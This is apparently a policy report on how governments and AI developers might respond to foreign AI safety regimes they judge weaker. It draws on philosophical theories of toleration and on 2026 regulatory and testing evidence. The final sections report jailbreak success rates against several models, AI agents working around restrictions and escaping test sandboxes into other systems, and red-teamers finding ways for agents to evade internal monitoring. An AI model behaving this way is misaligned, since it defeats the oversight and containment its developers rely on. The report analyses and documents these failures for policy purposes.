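# How states and AI developers should treat foreign AI governance regimes they judge weaker

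## Differing AI safety rules and who must respond to them

Countries govern advanced artificial intelligence differently, and a government or company in one country will sometimes conclude that another country does too little to guard against the dangers. For example, a model might be able to help people break into hospital computers, and the foreign rules might not require anyone to test for that before release. The government or company could protest, keep the foreign product out, withhold its own technology, or do nothing. Political philosophers have long debated the more general question of which such responses are permissible, under the name of toleration between states. Toleration here means, roughly, choosing for a reason not to interfere with something one judges wrong. Discussing the AI version of this question first requires some definitions and a description of the current rules.

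### Basic terms

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, regulators, tests, enforcement and formal commitments a country uses to limit the dangers of AI. The definition covers more than statutes because much of what the United States government does about AI rests on letters, requests and pledges. One regime is weaker, or less protective, than another if it protects people less from a stated danger, so a regime with fewer or milder rules is not necessarily weaker.

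Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and the frontier developers that build them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others. Because the frontier keeps moving, legislators use thresholds they can measure. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much, so some models exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

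Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on the company's servers but has no comparable way to retrieve copies on other people's machines.

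Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods abroad, which for AI are mainly advanced chips. American controls on "dual-use" goods, those with both civil and military uses, rest on a 2018 statute. Under it, the Commerce Department can also send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for particular exports. Just Security, in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, notes that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chip shipments to China.

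In economics, an externality is a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke. If one country lets a developer release an untested model and criminals use it against banks in another, some of the harm from the first country's rules falls on people who had no vote on them. Regulatory arbitrage, another term from economics, means moving an activity to the place with the lightest rules, as a developer would if it moved its training or releases to a country that doesn't require testing.

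### The main regimes in December 2026

The European Union has the most extensive statute, the AI Act. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing an information request is itself an offence, as The Next Web reports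 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In practice, the Commission's AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers and holds its formal powers in reserve. It may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 staff by 2030, and that planned staffing looks inadequate. A package of amendments to the Act postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is built into a regulated product. The package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, starting 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*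 (2026).

American federal policy is harder to describe because the written rules and the practice differ. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework. The framework lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing requirement.

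Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and that the letter departed from three Commerce advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of software is not an export. The reported trigger was a method for bypassing the models' safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Commerce relaxed the controls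 at the end of June, and Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. It points out that two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. The description seems fair for the leading American companies. Outsiders cannot check how far the licensing extends beyond them, because the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is not known which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The framework does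 leave out open models, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The framework exists alongside an accord that Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

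Congress has passed no frontier AI law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

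Several American states have passed their own AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is uncertain how long such state laws will survive. A Trump administration executive order directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws as targets (Jenner & Block, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in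 Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*), and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

China regulates AI mainly through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Labelling rules have required visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added provisions on monitoring AI risks. Much of this regulation concerns content, including political content. The 2023 measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to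 research that never reaches the public or to the use of Chinese companies' open weights abroad.

Among the major AI powers, the United Kingdom comes closest to having no AI-specific law. It relies mostly on general law and existing regulators, and in August 2025 the government was still putting off AI legislation (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Its AI Security Institute shows that a country can have real technical capacity with hardly any AI statute. The institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding, tests models in cooperation with their developers.

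Many other governments work partly through regional bodies. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, summarises a study by Cambridge researchers of 327 official documents and press releases from four international forums, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The researchers concluded that different tools, from supervised trials to mandatory safeguards, reach equivalent results. However, official documents are good evidence of what governments intend but much weaker evidence of how well anyone is protected.

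### Governments and developers

A government has the public authority to legislate for its own market, control exports, tax imports and sign treaties, and it acts in the name of its population. When it objects to a foreign regime, it deals with another government that has the same standing.

Developers such as Anthropic and DeepSeek have no public mandate and cannot make rules that bind their competitors. They do control where and to whom they sell, whether they publish their weights, and which precautions they keep where no law requires them. These choices can have wide effects. The Commerce Department's letter concerned foreigners, but Anthropic chose to comply in a way that cut off Americans too. Developers also have political influence. Kraus recounts that Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral and a former minister, warned in 2023 that the costs of complying with the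 AI Act could kill the company. Later that year France opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, though it had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier.

A developer, unlike a state, can be subject to several regimes at once. An American company that sells in France is subject to the EU AI Act there, to state law in California, and to any private requests from the US government. It usually has to decide which of these standards to apply in a country that requires less.

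### The possible responses

Either party, faced with a regime it judges too weak, can do one or more of the following:

- Endorse it: conclude on reflection that the rules are good enough, and drop the objection.
- Tolerate it: keep the objection and, for a reason, leave the regime alone.
- Criticise it: state the objection, in public or in private, with no penalty attached.
- Set conditions on market access: admit foreign models only if they meet one's own rules, or, for a developer, sell only to customers who accept its safeguards.
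- Deny inputs: withhold chips, models, weights or technical help.
- Coerce: threaten or impose penalties, such as tariffs or sanctions, until the rules change. A developer can do little here beyond threatening to leave.
- Lower one's own standards to match: relax domestic rules, or drop voluntary precautions, so as not to lose business to the weaker regime.

Pressure is any deliberate attempt to change another country's rules, and public criticism is its mildest form. A government exercises restraint when it doesn't use threats, penalties or denial to change those rules, so it can still criticise them openly. Whether a measure counts as pressure depends on its purpose. The EU applies the AI Act to American models to protect people in Europe, and it could do so without wanting to change American law. A ban on chip sales to a country might aim to change its safety rules, or only to keep the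 chips from its army.

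## What toleration is and how it differs from acceptance

To tolerate something is to put up with it, and people can put up only with what they object to. Nobody tolerates a law they admire. The political philosopher Rainer Forst, in *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), develops an earlier analysis by Preston King and finds three components in toleration, each of them a kind of reason:

- Objection: a reason for thinking the other party's belief or practice wrong.
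- Acceptance: a reason for putting up with it anyway. This reason outweighs the objection but does not remove it, so the tolerant party goes on thinking the practice wrong.
- Rejection: a reason strong enough to end the toleration.

### A worked example

Suppose state A requires outside experts to test every frontier model before release for its ability to help with hacking. State B lets developers run those tests themselves and publish a summary. Officials in A object that B's rule is inadequate, because a developer racing a competitor has a motive to test lightly.

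They may still have reasons to leave the rule alone. They might think that B's people are entitled to make their own laws, or that threats would lead B's regulator to stop warning A about dangerous flaws. If these considerations outweigh the objection, A tolerates the rule. Now suppose B lets a developer release a model after the developer's own tests have shown that it can break into hospital networks. A's officials may decide that neither B's right to legislate nor its warnings outweigh their objection to this, and then they have a reason for rejection.

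B's regime now falls into three zones. A agrees with some of it, perhaps a duty to report serious incidents, and has nothing to tolerate there. A thinks self-testing is wrong but tolerable, and that releasing a model known to be dangerous is intolerable. Forst insists on three zones rather than two. Without the middle zone, a government would sort foreign rules only into those it agreed with and those it fought, which would leave no room for toleration. Because one regime can have parts in every zone, there is often no single answer to whether A tolerates "B's regime".

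Reaching the limit of toleration does not settle what A should do next. Forst notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Toleration*, that reasons for rejection leave open which means of intervention are appropriate. A could protest, refuse to admit the model, or impose sanctions, and each needs its own justification.

### Attitudes that resemble toleration

If A's officials studied B's results and concluded that self-testing works about as well as outside testing, they would endorse the rule. They would no longer be tolerating it, because toleration requires an objection.

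Indifference also involves no objection. Bernard Williams, in an essay in Heyd's collection *Toleration* (1996), describes how indifference spread after Europe's wars of religion. Some people came to doubt that anyone could know which church was right, and others decided that God did not much mind how Christians worshipped. Both groups stopped wanting to persecute, but they no longer cared enough to need tolerance. Williams therefore separates the practice of toleration, in which one group puts up with another, from the tolerant attitude. Outsiders usually see only a government's practice, so a foreign ministry's silence about B's testing rules could mean that it is tolerant or that it has never read them.

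A party that would gladly interfere but cannot is resigned. Forst requires toleration to be voluntary, and he calls the powerless version mere enduring.

Recognizing another state means treating it as an equal member in good standing, which goes further than leaving it alone. A state could, for example, decline to interfere with the AI rules of a government it has no diplomatic relations with. Goethe thought tolerance should be a temporary stage on the way to recognition, and added that "to tolerate means to insult." John Rawls uses "tolerate" in a stronger sense than this report does, since for him tolerating another society includes treating it as an equal.

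Complicity means contributing to the wrong. Toleration requires A not to interfere with B, but it doesn't require A to help. If A's government lent computing power to developers who had moved to B to escape outside tests, it would be taking part in what it objects to. Forst's related idea of "false toleration" means passively putting up with an offence one ought to reject, so unlike complicity it doesn't require a contribution. A state that stops selling chips to B may only want to avoid complicity in B's untested models, though to outsiders this can look like pressure on B.

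### Whether a weak party can be tolerant

Most countries have no frontier developer and little prospect of changing American or Chinese rules. Whether they can tolerate those rules, or only endure them, depends on whether toleration requires an actual ability to interfere, which is disputed. In *A Multirelational Account of Toleration*, Ferretti and Lægaard (2013) set out what they call the classical analysis, which does require it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* likewise refers to authorities restraining a power they have. On this view, a small country that leaves American law alone is not tolerating it.

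Williams explains in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* why the classical view seems natural. People usually discuss toleration in connection with laws, which the stronger group makes, so in practice that group does the tolerating. But groups of equal power can hold the same attitudes. In his essay in Heyd's collection, he adds that a sect that longs to suppress its rivals is intolerant even if it has no way to do so. It would be odd if the weak could be intolerant but never tolerant. Forst likewise holds that a minority is tolerant if it believes it would not suppress others even if it had the power.

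The reply is convincing about toleration as an attitude, but the classical analysis still holds for toleration as a practice. The reply also creates a problem of evidence, because nobody can observe what a weak state would do with power it lacks, and a government that has merely given up has an incentive to describe its resignation as principle. The best available evidence is how the state uses the power it has. Even a small country can criticise foreign rules in public, refuse to buy an AI model for its hospitals, or offer its vote in an international body in exchange for changes.

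The components of toleration may also be spread across several people in a government. Ferretti and Lægaard discuss two plans for mosques that Copenhagen's municipal council considered between 2009 and 2011. Opponents, most prominently the Danish People's Party, objected loudly but had no power to decide the matter. The council had that power, but most of its members had no objection, and it approved both plans. Neither group's position fits the classical definition of toleration on its own, but Ferretti and Lægaard argue that the case as a whole is still one of toleration because objection, power and acceptance are all present and affect one another. A country's response to foreign AI rules can look much the same, with legislators who object, a trade ministry that holds the power, and diplomats who supply the reasons for restraint.

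Heyd holds that governments cannot strictly be tolerant at all, because a state has no likes and dislikes of its own to suspend. That seems right about a liberal state and its citizens' religions, on which the state is supposed to have no opinion. It fits foreign affairs less well, because governments take official positions on other countries' laws and can decide not to act on those positions.

### Aims, institutions, effects and the state

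"Tolerating a foreign regime" can mean tolerating at least four things: its aims, such as preventing cyberattacks or controlling political speech; its institutions, meaning the laws, regulators and tests used to pursue those aims; its effects on its own people and on others; and the state behind it, with its government and population. A judgement about one of these does not settle the others.

China's assessment and filing rules for generative AI show how a state can tolerate an institution while rejecting its aims. A liberal democracy can entirely reject the aim of controlling political content but still leave the filing system alone, because the system governs services inside mainland China and a regulator that already examines models could also check them for dangers that worry everyone. The democracy can do this without approving of censorship, and can keep condemning it in public.

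Conversely, a government can share the aim of a foreign regime and object only to its rules. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord. A European government might share the aim of keeping dangerous models in check but conclude that a merely moral commitment cannot be the main safeguard for models used worldwide. It could then press Washington for a statute.

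Whether a state tolerates a foreign institution can also depend on where its effects occur. State A might tolerate self-testing in State B while B's models stay in B, but not once they cause harm in A, which is where many theories set the limit of toleration. A government can also oppose a rule without turning against the state that made it, as allies do in most trade disputes.

Heyd's own theory bears on the last of the four. He argues that, strictly speaking, people tolerate only other people. A tolerant person shifts attention from the objectionable belief to the person who holds it, which Heyd compares to seeing the duck in a drawing that also shows a rabbit. If states did the same, A's officials would shift their attention from B's testing rule to the people in B who made it and live under it. This partly explains why foreigners' laws deserve patience, but it is a poor guide when the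 rule endangers people who had no part in making it. Heyd himself accepts that attention should return to the action when it is especially harmful.

### Four conceptions, and which could hold between rivals

Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration, which differ in how the parties relate to one another. All four describe people living under one government, so applying them to states takes some care.

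Under the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts the authority's supremacy. In the Edict of Nantes of 1598, Henry IV of France allowed Protestants to live in his kingdom without being "vexed, molested, or compelled" in religion. The crown set the terms, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Later writers judged this sort of toleration harshly. Kant wrote of its "arrogant name", and the French revolutionary Mirabeau said it smacked of tyranny (Forst 2014, *Toleration and Democracy*). Permission requires a superior, and neither the United States nor China would accept the other in that role. The permission conception could describe how a powerful state treats a dependent one, for example by supplying chips on conditions it can change at will.

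The coexistence conception applies to parties of roughly equal strength who prefer a truce to a fight. Forst's example, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, is unusually close to the international case because the tolerating parties ruled territories. Catholic and Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire had fought until it was clear that neither side could win a lasting victory. They then agreed that each prince would decide the religion of his own lands. Neither side had come to respect the other's faith, and both regarded the peace as temporary. The peace did not cover Calvinists or Anabaptists. Growing tensions eventually led to the Thirty Years War, after which the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 extended equal status to Calvinists.

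The Peace of Augsburg gave freedom of conscience to princes but not to their subjects, who had to conform or emigrate except in cities of mixed religion. Similarly, when A leaves B's weak AI rules alone, the people of B get only the protection B gives them, even if they want more. This kind of coexistence also lasts only while power is balanced, because a side that pulls ahead loses its reason for restraint. Williams adds that parties who see this coming are tempted to strike first. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI within a few years, or fears that its rival will get one, faces the same temptation.

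Forst describes a more stable form of coexistence, in which all sides submit to a neutral supreme power, but no such power exists above rival states. Williams would not call the ordinary form toleration. In his view, a tolerant attitude involves believing that the other side has a right to be left alone, and someone who holds back because the balance of power is too delicate to disturb does not have that attitude. A truce can still be well worth having. Thomas Scanlon, in *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, observes that even if tolerance is only second best, it would be a vast improvement on sectarian bloodshed.

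On the respect conception, the parties regard each other as moral and political equals and accept that rules binding everyone should be justifiable to everyone. Forst traces this conception to the revolutionary changes that began in the sixteenth century in the Netherlands and later in England, America and France. The conception has two versions. Formal equality applies the same rules to everyone and confines differences to private life. Forst's example is the French view that religious headscarves have no place in state schools. Qualitative equality allows exceptions where uniform rules would favour the established way of life. In AI policy, formal equality would suggest a single testing rule for all countries, while qualitative equality would let countries meet a common standard through different institutions.

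Forst's argument is about citizens who make law together, and states have no common legislature. Rival states could still show a thinner form of respect based on what he calls reciprocity. A would demand of B only what it would accept if B demanded it of A. If A refused to let foreign inspectors examine its own developers, it could not insist on inspecting B's. Rivals can follow this rule without liking or trusting each other, and unlike a truce, it gives the stronger side a reason to continue doing so.

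The esteem conception is more demanding, since it requires one to find real value in the other party's beliefs while thinking them worse than one's own. Forst's encyclopedia entry describes something like it in Hindu thought, where other religions may contain part of the truth. An official who wants strict AI legislation could feel this way about Britain, admiring its AI Security Institute but regretting its lack of a statute. Esteem would be too narrow as a general policy between rivals, because the hard cases are regimes in which one finds little to admire.

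### The paradoxes applied

Several paradoxes arise from the definition, and some of them affect how a government should reason about foreign AI rules.

One paradox of toleration is the tolerant racist. If tolerance is simply not acting on an objection, then a racist who refrains from discriminating is tolerant, and the more prejudice he holds back, the more tolerant he is. Forst concludes that some objections do not qualify as grounds for toleration, and that the racist should lose his prejudice rather than be praised for restraining it. Philosophers disagree about which objections do qualify. Peter Nicholson accepts only moral disapproval, while Baroness Warnock thinks she is being tolerant when she says nothing about a daughter's boyfriend who wears sandals with a suit. John Horton, who reviews their dispute in Heyd's collection, takes the middle position that dislike can be enough when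 a person has the right to impose it, as when a host who dislikes smoke lets guests smoke.

Commercial rivalry is the most likely source of false objections in AI policy. Suppose A complains about B's testing rules only because they let B's companies release models sooner and win customers. Unlike racism, wanting those customers isn't immoral, but it also isn't a judgement that the rules protect people badly, so A has no objection to the rules for toleration to overcome. On Horton's reasoning, A might count as tolerating the competition if it could lawfully tax B's products and chose not to, but it would not be tolerating B's safety regime.

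Governments usually have mixed motives. One rough check is whether A would make the same complaint about the same rule in a country with no AI industry. Another is whether A would be satisfied if B tightened its tests but kept winning customers. Lost business can also be a symptom of a real safety problem, for instance when developers leave A to avoid its tests. A is then objecting that people lose protection, which does qualify as the kind of objection toleration requires.

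Another paradox, concerning acceptance, is how it can be morally right for A to put up with B's rules if A thinks they are morally wrong. According to Forst, King answers by comparing objections, since acting on one may bring about something even more objectionable. For example, if threats would lead B to hide its test results, A has a safety reason to tolerate a rule it opposes on safety grounds. Forst himself ranks the reasons instead. Objections may come from one party's particular outlook, but the reasons that limit what people may impose on one another must be ones that all of them could accept.

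Forst supports this by arguing that reason alone can neither verify nor refute the positions in some disagreements, so people can think their own view right and still see that it is not enough to justify coercion. This argument works well for religion but only partly for AI testing. Reasonable people differ on how much risk a society should accept for faster medical research, which is a question of values, so A has good reason to be modest about its own answer. It has less reason for modesty about whether self-testing misses dangerous abilities, because that is a question of fact and experiments could settle much of it. If good evidence showed that B's tests failed, A could not easily justify staying silent by calling the disagreement reasonable.

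Drawing the limit of toleration creates a paradox. Whoever declares another party intolerable looks intolerant to that party, and many groups have persecuted others after first calling them intolerant. Sceptics such as Stanley Fish conclude that every limit is arbitrary. Forst replies that a limit is defensible if the reasons for it hold equally for both sides. A can test its own position against this standard. If A calls B reckless for releasing models without outside tests but exempts its own favoured developers from such tests, B has no reason to respect the limit.

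### Whether toleration is good in itself

Forst calls toleration a "normatively dependent" concept, meaning that the reasons for it must come from outside the concept, such as from peace, justice, self-government or fear of war. Without such reasons, nobody can say whether an act of toleration is admirable or cowardly. This is consistent with Ferretti and Lægaard's treatment of toleration as a descriptive term, under which one can establish that A tolerates B's rules without knowing whether A should. A government therefore cannot decide from the definition alone how to treat a regime it thinks weaker, but it can use the definition to identify which reasons it needs and to find arguments that lack one of them.

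Not everyone accepts this dependence. Forst's encyclopedia entry names Peter Balint, in *Respecting Toleration* (2017), and Chandran Kukathas, in *Let's get radical* (2020), as holding that toleration has independent value. If they are right, A has some reason for restraint even apart from peace or self-government, and needs a reason to interfere. Kukathas's *Toleration without limits* (2017) goes further, defending a reading of the seventeenth-century philosopher Pierre Bayle that denies politics any moral foundations and casts doubt on the legitimacy of political authority. That scepticism would weaken A's claim to correct B, but it would equally weaken the claim of B's government to decide which risks people at home and abroad should run. Even if toleration has some value of its own, A still has to weigh it against the danger of the models that B's rules allow.

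## What makes one AI safety regime weaker than another

A government that objects to foreign AI rules as too weak is making a factual claim, and it needs evidence. The text of the foreign law is the easiest evidence to find, but it is often the least informative. A judge can look at four things:

- Rules on paper: what laws, standards and formal commitments require.
- Enforcement: whether anyone checks, and what happens to developers who don't comply.
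- Practice: what developers actually do, such as the tests they run before release and the requests their models refuse.
- Outcomes: how much harm people suffer.

An AI safety regime is weaker than another if it protects people less well, so in principle the two should be compared by their outcomes. For common harms such as AI-assisted fraud, a government could count victims, though it would still have to work out which country's rules had allowed the model's release. Counting doesn't work for the rare disasters that frontier regulation is mainly meant to prevent, because a country could go ten years without testing any models and, with luck, never suffer a biological attack. Anyone comparing regimes on such dangers has to predict the harm, and developers' practice is usually the best predictor because it affects the harm most directly.

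### How the measures come apart

Europe has the strictest statute, but its leading developer, the French company Mistral, came last among the nine companies rated in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral scored 0.33, an F, on the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A. The top three companies, Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), are all American-owned, although the United States has no federal frontier AI law. Nationality explained little at the bottom of the table, where the three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China, and Mistral.

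Seven outside reviewers based the grades mainly on public documents, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Some of these companies' low marks may therefore reflect limited disclosure rather than careless safety practices. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Mistral's score is therefore evidence of what European rules achieved before enforcement, and a later edition might differ.

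The United States has had enforcement without a published rule. In June, for example, a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to switch off its models.

Developers have a mixed record of keeping their formal commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would treat as intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories it lists: MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did publish frameworks, but according to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

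A regime can also be strict about one danger and lax about another. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe what they heard at China's main AI conference in Shanghai. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Regulators paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and most Chinese labs treated safety as complying with the rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

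The models show the same pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. One could fairly conclude that China regulates chatbots more tightly and still know almost nothing about protection from cyberattacks.

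### The evidence that Chinese practice is weaker

One kind of evidence is what developers disclose. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs and used the figure in an argument for tighter chip controls. The count would also miss any tests that a lab showed only to its regulator or kept to itself. Still, outsiders can't rely on tests they never see, so the figure supports a complaint about transparency.

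Direct tests of models are stronger evidence. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In the most widely quoted result, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The American reference models complied with 8%. In a separate test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted to divert them from the user's task.

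The 94% is the rate at which DeepSeek complied under a jailbreak, though people often repeat it without that condition. The rate for direct requests can be much lower. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request, so a regulator who checked only those would have passed it. When the researchers simulated low-skill attackers trying to get past its safeguards, the attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

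How a tester runs a model also affects the results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's online service, so any filters DeepSeek adds to that service were absent. This is a fair test of what people get when they download the model, but it may understate the protection in DeepSeek's own app.

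Later test results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on it. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Anthropic's paper also cites an April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which found that the model failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models.

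Poor safeguards are less dangerous on a less capable model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, which the best models gained in 20 tasks on average.

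The testers had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance. Whether the American models are safer in practice depends on how well those safeguards hold up. Kimi K3, however, completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, from which the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had initial access. Moonshot also planned to release the weights within days, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

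Chinese evaluators have reached similar conclusions. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 leading developers worldwide. It reported in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that only the Claude and GPT families, from Anthropic and OpenAI, consistently scored above 80 for safeguards in its 2025 tests. This supports the American findings, but every other developer in the sample, whatever its nationality, sometimes scored 80 or lower. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy's tests of Chinese models have found high risks, but it has anonymised most of the results.

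Together, the tests are good evidence that Chinese models released in 2025 and the first half of 2026 had weaker protection against misuse than the best American ones. They don't show that the gap is permanent or that Chinese law caused it. Several people at the Shanghai conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving Chinese labs with too little computing power for testing. The gap may also be narrowing. In May 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of human control was stagnating. In October it reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for offensive hacking.

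### The evidence on the other side

Refusal tests measure how well a model resists bad users, but they are little evidence of whether a developer can contain and monitor its own agents. The leading American companies did poorly at this in 2026. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems.

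The same month as Anthropic's disclosure, the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

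These failures count against the American regime when it is judged on practice, and they matter more because the most capable agents are American. No federal law required the companies to contain or monitor those agents in any particular way. But counting incidents is a bad way to rank countries, because a country whose developers report nothing would appear to have no incidents. The public knows about the American failures largely because the companies disclosed them and, in OpenAI's case, gave outsiders access.

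It can also be unclear whose regime an incident reflects. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also escaped from a test environment in August 2026, but the environment was in Britain. The OECD's AI incident monitor attributes the escape to a configuration flaw that let the model reach the internet, and records no direct harm (*Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, 2026). The escape is evidence about the model's behaviour, but the testers were responsible for the faulty containment.

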